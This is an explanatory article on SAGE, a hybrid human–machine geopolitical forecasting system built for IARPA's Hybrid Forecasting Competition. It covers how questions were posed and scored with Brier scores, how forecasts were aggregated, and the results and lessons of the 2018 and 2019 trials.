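# SAGE, the human–machine forecasting system from USC's Information Sciences Institute: results and lessons

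## What SAGE was, and how its forecasts were made and scored

SAGE (Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events) was an online forecasting system that combined the judgement of several hundred people with automatic statistical forecasts. Its users put probabilities on the possible answers to questions about elections, armed conflict, disease outbreaks, oil prices and exchange rates. The Information Sciences Institute (ISI) of the University of Southern California led the team, which included researchers at Stanford, Fordham, Barnard College and the University of California, Irvine. The team built SAGE for the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a research programme that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) sponsored from 2017 to 2020. IARPA funds research for the US intelligence agencies.

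A hybrid forecast uses both human judgement and a machine model. SAGE combined them in two ways. It let people see the model's output before they answered, and a program combined their answers with the model's afterwards.

### The competition and its predecessor

IARPA had already run Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a four-year tournament for human forecasters that began in 2011. Research teams collected forecasts from large crowds and looked for better ways to elicit and average them. The best-known team, Good Judgment, alone gathered millions of forecasts, which IARPA (2017) later released to researchers. Other government programmes worked on automated prediction of events such as civil unrest. The new programme's manager complained in a set of planning slides, *HFC Proposers' Day* (Goldstein, 2016), that nearly all existing methods relied on either people or models, and that few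 researchers had studied how the two should interact.

Combining people and statistical models was meant to let each make up for the other's limits. A model can cover hundreds of questions consistently and with little effort, but it needs historical data. People can reason about an event without such data, but their time is limited. Goldstein therefore planned for 350 to 500 questions a year, more than three times as many as in ACE, so that teams would have to decide which questions were worth people's time. The slides ruled out both machine models with no people involved and methods that only averaged human forecasts.

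IARPA announced the Hybrid Forecasting Competition on 18 August 2017 (IARPA, 2017). Intelligence Community News' *IARPA launches Hybrid Forecasting Competition* names three teams, led by the University of Southern California (ISI's parent university), the defence contractor Raytheon BBN and the research company HRL Laboratories. Raytheon (2018) put its contract at $14.5 million. *HRL Researchers Receive IARPA Award for Hybrid Forecasting Competition* (HRL Laboratories, 2017) describes HRL's entry, MATRICS, but IARPA's programme page, *Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, lists only Raytheon BBN and ISI as prime performers. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, handled testing and evaluation. The research ended in May 2020, after nearly three years of a planned four.

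The evaluation had two trials, one in 2018 and one in 2019. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) explains that the organizers assigned forecasters to the research groups at random, so no group could win by recruiting better people. The source of the forecasters changed between the trials. The organizers compared the groups with a crowd working without machine help, in the style of ACE. This was fairer than using ACE's old scores, because a new crowd could answer the same questions over the same months.

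### One question, from text to forecast

*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a question as it appeared on SAGE. The question, about the price of gasoline in the Nairobi market in November 2019, opened on 4 September that year and closed on 29 November. The rules for settling it appeared below the question. The answer would come from market prices published by the Famine Early Warning Systems Network, and the rules specified which entries in the data file to read. From the Wednesday after the question closed, the organizers would check the file once a week until the figure appeared.

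Every forecasting question, which the competition called an "individual forecasting problem" (IFP), had two to five possible answers, exactly one of which would be correct. For questions about prices, the answers were usually ranges. *SAGE: A Hybrid Geopolitical Event Forecasting System* (Morstatter, Galstyan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a question about Japan's Nikkei 225 share index on 11 January 2019, with three answers: less than 20,550, between 20,550 and 21,750, and more than 21,750.

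*Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition* (Beger and Ward, 2018) describes how SAGE's data platform began work on a question that had a series of past values. The software compared the question's title with a set of known patterns, found the matching data and drew a chart. In 2019, about 45% of questions had a clearly matching series.

The software then ran a time-series model, a statistical model that projects past values into the future. The main one was ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average). It predicts the next value from recent values and recent prediction errors, working where necessary with the changes between periods instead of the values themselves. An automatic routine chose how many past values and errors to include. In 2019 the charts could also draw on three alternatives:

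- exponential smoothing, which gives recent values more weight than old ones;
- a random walk, which takes the latest value as the best guess for the next;
- M4-Metalearning, which blends several models.

In *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020) explain how SAGE converted a projected price into a probability for each answer to a multiple-choice question. The method assumed that the model's errors followed a bell curve, and gave each answer the share of the curve that fell within its range. Suppose the model projects a Nikkei close of 21,150, with a standard error of 600 points. The middle range extends one standard error either side of the projection, so it gets about 68%, and the two outer ranges get about 16% each. The screen showed the projection as a green line with a shaded band for the 95% confidence interval. SAGE updated the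 forecast when new data came in.

Users saw different things depending on their experimental group. Some saw only the chart, others saw the chart and the machine forecast, and in 2019 one group could also change the forecast's model and which part of the data it used. Below this, users had sliders for setting probabilities that had to add up to 100%, a box for written reasons, and a thread of other users' comments. They could ignore the machine forecast, and they could revise their own forecasts as often as they liked until the question closed. SAGE also offered training and a personalized ranking of questions.

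SAGE used other tools for questions without a data series. For a question about whether Pakistan would carry out or suffer an acknowledged national military attack before 1 February 2019, SAGE could map the question to categories in ICEWS, a database of political events, and show how often similar events had occurred. It displayed this in a grid with event types down the side and time along the bottom. The team also built models for some elections and leaders' resignations, and tools that used the answers to similar earlier questions.

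### No hand-made machine forecasts

The machine forecasts had to come from an automated system. Engineers could fix bugs, but they could not choose a data set and a model for the Nairobi question and tune the model by hand. Beger and Ward note that human forecasters with the skill to build their own models were free to do so.

The organizers also introduced some data sources mid-season, at times only a couple of hours before users could see the questions that depended on them, which left no time to build a specialized model. The competition therefore tested general-purpose software under time pressure, and a poor machine forecast in it is weak evidence about what a carefully built model of, say, Kenyan fuel prices could achieve.

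### From many forecasts to one

Each day SAGE had to turn the forecasts on a question into a single probability for each answer, a step known as aggregation. Some of those forecasts might be weeks old, and some came from people who had put little thought into them. Benjamin and colleagues describe the procedure, which comes down to five steps:

1. Keep the most recent 40% of the forecasts on the question.
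2. Discount the older ones among those that remain, with a weight that falls exponentially with age.
3. Give more weight to people with accurate track records, to people who revise often and in small steps, and to people who write longer reasons with more sources and figures.
4. Correct for misplaced confidence, first in the individual forecasts and then in their average.
5. Add the machine forecast, with a weight of its own.

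Forecasters have no track record at the start of a season, until enough questions have closed. The third step partly avoids this problem by using how forecasters revise their forecasts and the reasons they write, which are visible almost at once.

Step four makes two opposing corrections. Individual forecasters tend to be overconfident, so SAGE moved their probabilities away from 0% and 100%. An average of many forecasts tends to be underconfident. If ten people each have a different piece of evidence for the same answer, and each gives it 70%, their average is also 70%, but someone who knew all ten pieces would give a higher probability. SAGE corrected for this by extremizing, which moves the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. Together, the two corrections made SAGE's final forecast slightly more extreme than it would have been with neither.

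In an invented example, ten people have answered a yes/no question, and the first step keeps the four latest forecasts. The newest is 80% for "yes" and comes from someone with a strong record, so it gets a weight of 2. The next is 70%, with a weight of 1. The two oldest are both 60% and get a weight of 0.5 each. The weighted average is 72.5%, compared with 67.5% for a plain average of the four. A common way to extremize is to raise the odds to a power a little above 1. With a power of 1.2, and leaving out the correction to individual forecasts, 72.5% becomes about 76%. If the machine forecast is 60% and has the same weight as the four human forecasts combined, the final forecast is about 68%.

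In the 2019 trial, each team had 40 official "slots" and up to 60 experimental ones, and each slot could hold a different version of the team's method. Ten of the official slots were locked, but the team could adjust the other 30 during the season. Every slot had to produce a forecast for every question from the day it opened until the day it was settled. This arrangement was good for research, but it makes the results harder to interpret, because the best of dozens of slots will have done well partly by luck.

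### The Brier score

The competition measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast summed over the possible answers:

Brier score = Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here fᵢ is the probability on answer i, and oᵢ is 1 if that answer proves correct and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. Take a forecast of 70% "yes" and 30% "no":

- If the answer is "yes", the score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18.
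- If the answer is "no", the score is (0.7 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98.

A forecast that gives every answer the same probability scores 0.5 on a question with two possible answers, 0.67 with three and 0.8 with five, whichever answer turns out to be correct.

Under this rule, exaggerating a forecast worsens its expected score. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.42 by reporting 70% (0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98), 0.50 by reporting 90%, and 0.60 by reporting certainty.

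Ordered answers, such as price ranges, need a different version of the score, because the ordinary one ignores how far off a forecast was. Suppose the Nikkei closes below 20,550, in the lowest range. Two forecasters had each put 25% on that range, but the first had put the remaining 75% on the middle range and the second had put it on the top one. The ordinary score is 1.125 for both, although the first forecast was closer.

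The ordinal version cuts the list of answers at each possible point, scores each cut as a two-way question and averages the results. Three ranges allow two cuts. On the cut between the lowest range and the other two, both forecasters score 1.125. On the cut between the lower two ranges and the highest, the first forecaster scores 0 and the second 1.125. The first forecaster's average is therefore 0.56 and the second's is 1.125. Under this method, an even guess no longer has a fixed score. Over three ordered ranges, it scores 0.22 if the middle range is correct and 0.56 if either end is.

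Questions stayed open for between two weeks and the full eight months of the 2019 trial, so the organizers scored the forecast in force on each day and averaged over the days, which rewarded being right early. If a forecast on a yes/no question stands at 50% for the first half of the time the question is open and at 70% for the second half, it scores (0.5 + 0.18) / 2 = 0.34 if the answer is "yes". An individual's forecast stood until that person changed it. For the days before a person's first forecast on a question, the SAGE team filled in the median score of that person's experimental group, so that latecomers would not benefit from skipping the hard early weeks.

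Users chose many of their own questions, so someone who picked easy ones would look skilled on raw scores. To compare people, the team used a standardized Brier score, rescaled within each question to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose scores on an easy question average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.20, and scores on a hard one average 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.40. A score of 0.20 on the first and 0.70 on the second both become −0.5, half a standard deviation better than average. A standardized score shows only how a forecaster did relative to others, so someone can score well with poor forecasts if everyone else's were worse.

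### The publications

The fullest account of SAGE is a 2023 article in *AI Magazine*, with Daniel Benjamin as lead author, which describes the whole system and reports the 2019 trial. Morstatter and colleagues wrote a short demonstration paper on the user interface and the machine models. The main source for the 2018 trial is Beger and Ward, who supplied SAGE's time-series software and compared its forecasts with those of volunteers and paid workers.

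Abeliuk and colleagues estimate how much weight people gave the machine forecasts, and Himmelstein and colleagues use both trials to ask how early one can identify a skilled forecaster. Yuzhong Huang and others write about aggregating forecasts with a neural network, and Regina Joseph and Pavel Atanasov about training forecasters. Zellner, Abbas and colleagues (2021) review the wider literature in *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods*. The forecasts from the 2019 trial are public in two Harvard Dataverse collections, one for SAGE and one for a separate control group, who saw neither data charts nor machine forecasts.

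## The 2018 trial, and the change in how forecasters were recruited

IARPA planned to run the competition with volunteers. Its launch announcement, reprinted by Intelligence Community News, referred to thousands of them. *HFC Challenge*, a recruitment notice on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, gave 7 March 2018 as the starting date and offered a second intake in mid-April because of "a very high volume of interest".

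Himmelstein and colleagues report that 1,939 of the volunteers on SAGE completed the entry surveys, which took 51 minutes on average, but only 559 (29%) went on to forecast, and 326 (17%) made at least five forecasts. Those 326 had an average age of 44, and 15% were women. They were unpaid and could answer as many questions as they liked. On average they tried 14 of the trial's 188 questions, but the standard deviation was 26, so a few enthusiasts did much of the forecasting.

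### Paid workers join two of the three groups

The SAGE team had designed the trial to measure how charts and machine forecasts affected people's accuracy. Beger and Ward describe three groups that answered the same questions. The control group saw neither aid, the chart-only group saw a chart of past values, and the chart-and-model group saw the chart and the machine forecast. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of a chart, and comparing the last two would show the effect of adding a machine forecast.

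There was too little activity for this to work. From 2 May, eight weeks into the trial, the organizers added paid Mechanical Turk workers to the control and chart-and-model groups, where they soon made most of the forecasts. The chart-only group still consisted entirely of volunteers, so direct comparisons between groups now mixed the effect of the screen with the effect of who was looking at it. Among volunteers alone, the mean Brier score was 0.30 in the control group and 0.25 in the chart-only group. Including paid workers raised the control group's score to about 0.43, which made the benefit of charts look much larger.

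Other problems would have weakened the experiment anyway. Only about a third of the questions had a data series, so all three groups saw the same screen for most questions. Early bugs produced wrong or outdated charts and bad machine forecasts. Beger and Ward could not reconstruct exactly what each user had seen.

### Volunteers, workers and the machine

Beger and Ward analysed the period from 2 May to 2 August, when volunteers and workers were both active. This period yielded 48,931 forecasts on 156 questions: 39,140 from workers, 7,816 from volunteers and 1,975 from the machine. Volunteers had the best mean Brier score, at 0.32, followed by the machine at 0.39 and the workers at 0.43.

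These averages cover different sets of questions, because the machine could forecast only 49 of the 156. The table separates those 49 from the 101 questions with no data series. (The other six had a chart but no machine forecast.)

| Forecasters | No data series | Machine forecast available |
|---|---|---|
| Workers, control | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Workers, chart and model | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Volunteers, control | 0.31 | 0.28 |
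| Volunteers, chart only | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Volunteers, chart and model | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Machine | – | 0.39 |

On the questions the machine could answer, workers matched its accuracy and all three groups of volunteers beat it. The workers' overall score of 0.43 looks worse than the machine's only because it includes harder questions that the machine did not answer.

On average, volunteers beat workers in the same group by between 0.06 and 0.14. This gap is substantial, but it is little help in predicting the score of any single forecast. In a regression on all the human forecasts, the type of forecaster, the type of question and the aids on the screen together explained about 1% of the variation in scores. Allowing each question its own level of difficulty raised this to 28%.

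The averages also count every forecast equally, whereas the competition scored the forecast in force on each day. A forecast made the day before a question closed counts as much as one made two months earlier, when the question was harder. Volunteers chose what to forecast and when, and some of their lead may come from those choices. The averages also describe single forecasts, and a crowd's combined forecast is usually better than a typical member's. A machine that only matches the typical worker could therefore still be less accurate than the average of the workers' forecasts.

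### Did charts and machine forecasts help?

In the same regression, people who saw a chart did slightly better and people who saw a machine forecast did slightly worse. Both effects were smaller than the difference between volunteers and workers.

The scores in the table cast doubt on even these small effects. Chart-only volunteers beat control volunteers by 0.05 on questions with a machine forecast, all of which had charts, but they beat them by the same margin on questions without a chart. Chart-and-model volunteers did worse than control volunteers by 0.04 on questions with a machine forecast and by 0.07 on questions with no data. The volunteer groups evidently differed even when their screens were identical. The regression had no term for a person's group, so it could not separate that difference from the effects of charts and models. Among workers, who made far more forecasts, seeing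 both aids made almost no difference (0.38 against 0.39).

Beger and Ward considered whether charts had taught volunteers to think about past frequencies even on questions without charts. But the chart-and-model volunteers, who also saw charts, did worse than the control volunteers on those questions. And within the chart-only group, people who had made few forecasts did as well on them as people who had made many.

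Beger and Ward also looked at ten questions on which the machine beat every human group. Its scores were 55% better than the average across groups, so anyone who followed it should have done very well. Yet volunteers who could see its forecasts scored 24% worse than average, while control volunteers scored 13% better and chart-only volunteers 4% better. This may be because people mostly ignored the machine. Abeliuk and colleagues estimate that forecasters put about 86% of the weight on their own prior view.

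Beger and Ward concluded that the chart-only volunteers were clearly the best group, for reasons they could not identify, and they were reluctant to attribute everything to coincidence. Chance seems a more likely explanation than they allowed. Only 20 chart-only volunteers and 8 control volunteers answered any of those ten questions, and in groups that small a few skilled and very active people can shift the average. The regression also did not account for repeated forecasts by the same person, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

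### Which questions suited the machine

Beger and Ward broke down the 49 questions by data source. The table starts with the sources on which the machine did best relative to volunteers.

| Subject or source | Questions | Machine | Workers | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict events, more than two answers | 4 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Boko Haram killings | 2 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
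| Hacking incidents | 2 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| International Monetary Fund data | 1 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Share prices | 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Gold price | 3 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| US energy agency data, such as oil prices | 5 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| OECD data, such as interest rates | 7 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Oil production | 5 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Earthquakes | 2 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
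| Armed conflict events, yes/no | 7 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Other | 2 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Food price index | 3 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Other financial data | 2 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.29 |

The machine's clear wins were all on questions about counts built from event data: conflict events (where the question had more than two possible answers), killings by the Nigerian armed group Boko Haram, and hacking incidents. To see the trend, a person has to download a list of incidents and add them up by month. Beger and Ward suggest that many users lacked the technical skill to do this.

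Volunteers did especially badly on these questions, worse even than the workers. They averaged 0.79 on the conflict questions with more than two answers. Someone who gives five ordered ranges equal probabilities can never score worse than 0.60, so if those answers were ordered ranges, as one would expect for counts, volunteers would have done better by giving every range the same probability.

People did better than the machine on food prices, finance, oil production and yes/no conflict questions. The machine scored 0.61 on the yes/no conflict questions, worse than the 0.50 that anyone gets by always answering 50%. Beger and Ward suspected a problem in the step that turned a projected count into probabilities, because the same software did well on conflict questions with more than two possible answers.

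They also had more general explanations for the human lead. A person can use this week's news, while a model built on monthly data gets no new information until the next monthly figure comes out. On a question open for a month or two, the software might produce only one or two different forecasts. Some of its data were also out of date, so it had to project further ahead than a person who looked up the latest figure.

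The machine clearly did better on questions from three sources, but those sources had only eight questions in total, and Beger and Ward warned that the pattern might be random. In the larger 2019 trial, the team found no type of question on which people or machines consistently did better. The explanation about event data is plausible, but eight questions are too few to establish it.

### The wrong chart for Iraq's oil

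OPEC, the organization of oil-exporting countries, publishes its production figures in monthly PDF reports. Software has difficulty extracting numbers from them, so SAGE used a different source. For a question about how much crude oil Iraq would produce in May 2018, that source's figures were so far off that the chart placed production in the wrong answer range. The machine forecast used the same figures.

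People who saw the wrong chart did not always score worse than those who saw neither the chart nor the forecast. Among volunteers, those who saw only the chart did best, at 0.07, followed by the control group, which saw neither, at 0.11, and those who saw both, at 0.45. Among workers, those who saw both did better than those who saw neither, at 0.18 against 0.35. The control and chart-only volunteers made just five forecasts each, so the case is weak evidence of how people respond to a misleading chart.

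It is more useful as an example of how the machine forecasts failed. The machine scored 0.25 on this question with the wrong input data, and a better statistical model would not have fixed the error. After the 2019 trial, Benjamin and colleagues named bad data as the main cause of poor machine forecasts.

### The paid panel of 2019

For the 2019 trial, the organizers replaced the volunteers with Mechanical Turk workers. CloudResearch, a company that runs online studies, selected and managed the workers. It invited people who had taken part in long-running studies and said they were interested in this one, and told them the workload and pay in advance. Staff read the forecasts each week and, during the season, removed people whose written reasons were poor. SAGE had 547 of these forecasters, and the separate control platform had 538 from the same pool.

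Each week, forecasters had to make at least five forecasts, including three revisions of earlier ones where possible. Benjamin and colleagues report that forecasters earned $20 a week, with accuracy prizes of $200, $100 and $50 at the midpoint and end of the season. CloudResearch reports pay of $8–10 an hour for a weekly task of two to three hours, or about $560 in base pay, plus a lottery at the same two points for an extra $100, based on forecast quality. The base pay figures may be compatible, since $20 a week comes to $560 over 28 weeks and $700 over the full 35, but the two descriptions of the prizes do not match.

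Retention was high. Of the 1,295 people who started in the first week, 89.7% completed at least 28 of the 35 weeks and 57% completed all 35. CloudResearch had promised that 80% of participants would complete 80% of the sessions. In an earlier 16-week stage, apparently the 2018 trial, 60% of participants had completed every week. CloudResearch says it regularly retains 70–80% of participants in less demanding studies.

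These figures come from a company advertising its own service, and the company gives no numbers to support its claim that participants from other platforms produced "subpar results". But the panel was more active than the volunteers. In Himmelstein and colleagues' data, the average SAGE forecaster answered 55 different questions in 2019, compared with 14 in 2018.

Benjamin and colleagues complained that the recruitment system "prioritized retention over accuracy incentives", and that the rules limited their ability to add their own rewards. The pay structure supports the first complaint. A forecaster whose work passed the quality check earned the same $20 however accurate the forecasts were, and could earn far more over the season by participating than by winning a prize.

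Neither trial tested whether bigger prizes would have made the forecasts more accurate. The 2018 volunteers earned nothing and still beat the paid workers, so interest in forecasting may matter more than money. The organizers also had good reason to care about retention, because a shortage of active forecasters had spoiled the 2018 experiment. The 2019 control group came from the same pool as SAGE's forecasters, so weak incentives cannot easily explain a difference between the control group and SAGE.

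The 2018 results suggest that replacing volunteers with paid workers produced many more forecasts, but individually less accurate ones. In the three months that Beger and Ward studied, workers made five times as many forecasts as volunteers, and averaging the forecasts of a larger crowd can make up some of the lost accuracy. The 2019 panel may also have been better than the workers of 2018, because CloudResearch had learned from the earlier stage. Beger and Ward thought it plausible that some workers consistently beat the average volunteer, but they did not check.

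One result points the other way. On a political knowledge quiz that asked people how confident they were in each answer, Himmelstein and colleagues classed 67% of the 2019 forecasters as overconfident, compared with 39% of the 2018 volunteers. The 2019 quiz was much shorter, so the comparison is rough.

The switch to paid workers probably also made it easier for a hybrid system to show a gain. A machine can improve the crowd's average more if it is about as accurate as the typical forecaster than if it is less accurate. An improvement measured with paid workers in 2019 might therefore be smaller with a crowd like the 2018 volunteers.

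### Finding the good forecasters early

With either kind of crowd, SAGE had to identify its better forecasters before it could give them more weight. The 2018 entry surveys included four tests of reasoning and number skills, two questionnaires on thinking style, and the political quiz. Himmelstein and colleagues compared the results with the later accuracy of the 326 volunteers who had made at least five forecasts.

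Each measure by itself predicted accuracy only weakly. The combined reasoning score correlated with accuracy at 0.20 to 0.22, depending on the accuracy metric, and political knowledge correlated at about 0.1. Together with age, gender and education, the surveys explained 14% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. Education accounted for 44% of the explained differences, reasoning for 21% and thinking style for 19%.

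Past accuracy was a better guide once enough questions had been settled. Volunteers' accuracy on the first 94 questions to be settled correlated at 0.36 to 0.40 with their accuracy on the other 94, so skill was fairly stable. To find out how soon a track record became useful, the researchers recalculated each volunteer's accuracy after every ten settled questions, up to 80, and used it to predict accuracy on the remaining 108.

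Past performance, which included how active people were as well as how accurate, became a better predictor than the test scores after only 20 questions had settled. By then the average volunteer had made 36 forecasts. Until about 40 questions had settled, the best single predictor was the total number of forecasts a person had made. This partly reflects how often people revised their answers, because the analysis counted the number of different questions separately. After 40 questions, measured accuracy became the best predictor.

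The figure of 20 questions makes the track record look somewhat more useful than it was. By a standard measure that penalizes a statistical model for complexity, adding past performance did not clearly improve the model until 60 questions had settled.

The pattern was similar among the paid workers in 2019, and past performance was again the better predictor of accuracy after 20 questions. Activity was less informative, probably because the weekly task made everyone similarly active. Education no longer predicted accuracy, and few of the workers had a degree.

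The researchers then tested how much this knowledge improved a combined forecast, using the last 64 questions of the 2018 trial and 202 volunteers. Weighting everyone equally gave a Brier score of 0.271. Weighting people by their survey results alone lowered it to 0.239, and adding the most elaborate measure of past accuracy lowered it only to 0.236. Weighting them by simple average accuracy, without the surveys, gave 0.251. A system could have the survey results before anyone made a forecast, but the researchers used earlier questions from the same trial to decide how much each survey measure should count.

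## The 2019 trial: the hybrid against people alone and machines alone

In the 2019 trial, which ran from April to November, SAGE's forecasters and the control group answered the same 398 questions. Benjamin and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.3065 for SAGE's best official entry and 0.3398 for the control's best, so SAGE's score was about 10% lower. Among the experimental entries, the best scores were 0.3052 for SAGE and 0.3325 for the control, a gap of 8%.

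The improvement is modest. On a yes/no question, a forecaster who puts 59% on the correct answer scores about 0.34, and one who puts 61% on it scores about 0.30. Benjamin and colleagues give the effect size as a Cohen's d of 0.126, or about an eighth of a standard deviation.

They do not give a significance test for the gap. Both scores are also the best of many entries, so luck probably made both SAGE and the control look better than they are. If Cohen's d here uses the spread of scores across questions, a rough calculation suggests that two equally good systems answering separate sets of 398 questions would differ by this much about 8% of the time. SAGE and the control answered the same questions, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out, and the evidence is stronger than that figure suggests.

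IARPA lists "a 10 percent increase in accuracy over baseline" among the programme's accomplishments without naming a team, but the figure matches SAGE's result. It means a 10% reduction in squared error, not 10% more correct answers. Mesch (2020), in *It's Not Magic, It's Science*, a University of Southern California article, reported that SAGE beat two competing systems on more than 400 questions, but gave no scores. Mesch named only ISI and Raytheon BBN as finalists, so one of the two competitors may have been the control.

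### Where the improvement came from

After the season, the SAGE team recalculated the control's forecasts, adding SAGE's components one at a time.

| Forecasts and method | Approximate Brier score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Best control entry | 0.340 | – |
| Control forecasts with SAGE's aggregation | 0.330 | 31% |
| Control and SAGE forecasts with SAGE's aggregation | 0.308 | 97% |
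| The same, plus machine forecasts | 0.307 | 100% |

The change of aggregation method involved no machine forecasts and no new people, so a purely human system could have made it too. The winning method differed from the others by extremizing less. Early in the season it pulled the combined forecast away from 0% and 100%, and even at the end it extremized only lightly. This may have suited the 2019 panel, many of whom had looked overconfident on the entry quiz.

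Adding SAGE's forecasters closed another two-thirds of the gap, but this doesn't isolate the effect of seeing machine forecasts, because it also doubled the size of the crowd and brought in people using a different platform. Only 357 of the 547 added forecasters could see machine forecasts, and only on the 177 questions that had them. SAGE's users also had a research tool and a personalized ranking of questions, and some had training.

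Crowd size probably does not explain all of it. The control group averaged 200 forecasts per question, and doubling a crowd that large usually helps little. A better test would compare SAGE's forecasters alone with the control group's alone, using crowds of equal size and the same aggregation method. Benjamin and colleagues do not report this comparison, but other researchers could attempt it with the public data, which include both groups' forecasts, the machine forecasts, the questions, and their answers.

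Adding machine forecasts at the end closed the last 3% of the gap, about 0.001 on the Brier scale. This contribution probably looks small because it came last, when the crowd was at its largest and some of its members had already seen the machine forecasts.

A separate analysis, limited to questions that the team's strongest machine model could answer, suggests that the machines contributed more. Combined forecasts from people who could see machine forecasts scored 6% better than those from people who could not. Adding the machine forecast during aggregation improved scores by 2–3%. Neither effect was statistically significant on its own.

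Even if we accept these two effects as reported, they cannot account for the full 10% improvement. SAGE showed machine forecasts for only 44% of the questions. If scores on those questions were typical, an 8–9% improvement on them is about 4% across all questions. The results support the conclusion that SAGE as a whole beat the control and that machine forecasts probably contributed less than half of the improvement. This is weaker than Benjamin and colleagues' claim that including machine models was "key to improving accuracy".

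### The machine on its own

The team also scored its machine models without human input, on 153 questions for which all the models had forecasts. The best model, PHE2, averaged the forecasts of ARIMA and exponential smoothing. PHE2 and ARIMA each beat the average human forecast, but did slightly worse than the best aggregate of forecasts from people who saw charts without machine forecasts.

Benjamin and colleagues describe the human average as an average of forecasts in one place and as average performance in another. Average performance would be easier to beat, because a crowd's average forecast usually scores better than its typical member. PHE2 also had an advantage that ARIMA lacked, because it emerged from a pool of 28 candidates during the season, while SAGE used ARIMA throughout.

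People and machines tended to do badly on different questions, which is a good reason to combine their forecasts. Across the 153 questions, the correlation between PHE2's scores and those of the best human aggregate was only 0.3. For example, the crowd might put 80% on the correct answer to one yes/no question and 40% on the correct answer to another, while the machine puts 40% on the first and 80% on the second. Each scores 0.08 on one question and 0.72 on the other, for an average of 0.40. Averaging their forecasts puts 60% on the correct answer both times, for a score of 0.32. Averaging would gain nothing if both had put 80% on the first and 40% on the second.

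### Which questions suited the hybrid

A system could do better still if its designers could tell in advance when to trust the machine. The team looked for features of the questions and data that would predict this, but found no clear relationship.

Towards the end of the season, the team trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict which machine forecasts would do clearly worse than an even guess and, separately, which would beat the best human aggregate. They measured its success by AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1. On questions it had not trained on, the random forest reached 0.69 for the bad forecasts and 0.60 for those that beat the human aggregate.

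An AUC of 0.60 is too low to be much use for choosing between the machine and the crowd on each question, though Benjamin and colleagues thought it might have been enough to filter out likely failures if the trial had continued.

SAGE's accuracy varied consistently with answer format, but not with topic, region or duration. It did best on the 205 yes/no questions, with a standardized Brier score of −0.107. It did worst on the 39 questions that had more than two answers in no natural order, with a score of 0.180. The remaining 154 questions had ordered answers, such as price ranges.

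The article does not give SAGE's scores with and without machine forecasts by question type, so a good score on one type does not show that combining people with machines helped there. SAGE might have done just as well on yes/no questions without any machine forecasts.

### How much a machine forecast should count

At first, SAGE gave a machine forecast a fixed weight relative to the whole crowd, such as a quarter. Most of its 2019 entries, including the best one, counted a machine forecast as a certain number of human forecasts. On time-series questions, the best entry gave a machine forecast the same weight as eight forecasters of average skill, and on other questions, where the models were cruder, the same weight as four.

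Suppose people put 30% on an outcome and a time-series model puts 60% on it:

- With 24 average forecasters, the combined forecast is (24 × 30 + 8 × 60) / 32 = 37.5%.
- With two, it is (2 × 30 + 8 × 60) / 10 = 54%.

If the machine always had a quarter of the crowd's weight, the combined forecast would be 36% in both cases. The newer rule makes sense because an average of 24 people is more reliable than an average of two, while the model's reliability stays the same. The machine also gains influence when human forecasts are old or come from people with poor records. If all 24 people had only half the usual weight, the combined forecast would be 42%.

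The team then simulated spreading the same number of people across more questions by deleting random groups of users and recalculating the combined forecasts with and without the machine. Including machine forecasts protected accuracy as the crowd shrank, because the weighting rule moves the combined forecast towards the machine's when there are fewer people, and on time-series questions the machine was nearly as accurate as the best human aggregate.

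Benjamin and colleagues see the real advantage of a hybrid as its ability to handle more questions without more people, though they call the extent of this benefit "an open hypothesis". The simulation makes this advantage plausible for questions with a good data series, but fewer than half of the 2019 questions had one. For the rest, the team's models either covered very few questions or were inaccurate. The simulation also doesn't account for changes in behaviour. People who have to cover more questions may spend less time on each, but the users kept in the simulation had made their forecasts under the normal workload.

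### Lessons about data and models

Benjamin and colleagues advise others to "aim for depth, not breadth". The SAGE team had tried to produce machine forecasts for as many questions as possible, which sometimes meant using data that did not quite fit the question. The resulting forecasts tended to be extreme, and although some scored very well, more scored very badly.

The Brier score penalizes such failures heavily. A forecast of 95% on the wrong answer to a yes/no question scores 1.8, which is 1.3 worse than an even guess. This cancels out an improvement of 0.05 on each of 26 other questions.

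The machine-only results partly support the advice, because the models did worse than the best human aggregate partly due to a few very bad forecasts. But the team did not compare SAGE with a version that covered fewer questions. The advice also conflicts with the aim of using machines to cover questions that people have no time for. The system could instead keep the doubtful forecasts but move them closer to an even guess, or give them less weight.

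The team's other main lesson was that data quality mattered more than the choice of model. The OECD and OPEC sometimes revise past figures when they publish new ones. Technical faults in the team's own data platform also caused errors in the counts SAGE derived from ACLED, a database of armed conflict events. Finding such errors usually required rebuilding the series by hand from the original source.

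The team had first concentrated on choosing time-series models, which turned out to be the easier problem. PHE2 only slightly beat M4-Metalearning, and ARIMA alone did reasonably well, so there was little to gain by choosing between them. Benjamin and colleagues do not count how many failures came from bad data, but the wrong figures for Iraqi oil in 2018 had already shown that a data error could ruin a forecast.

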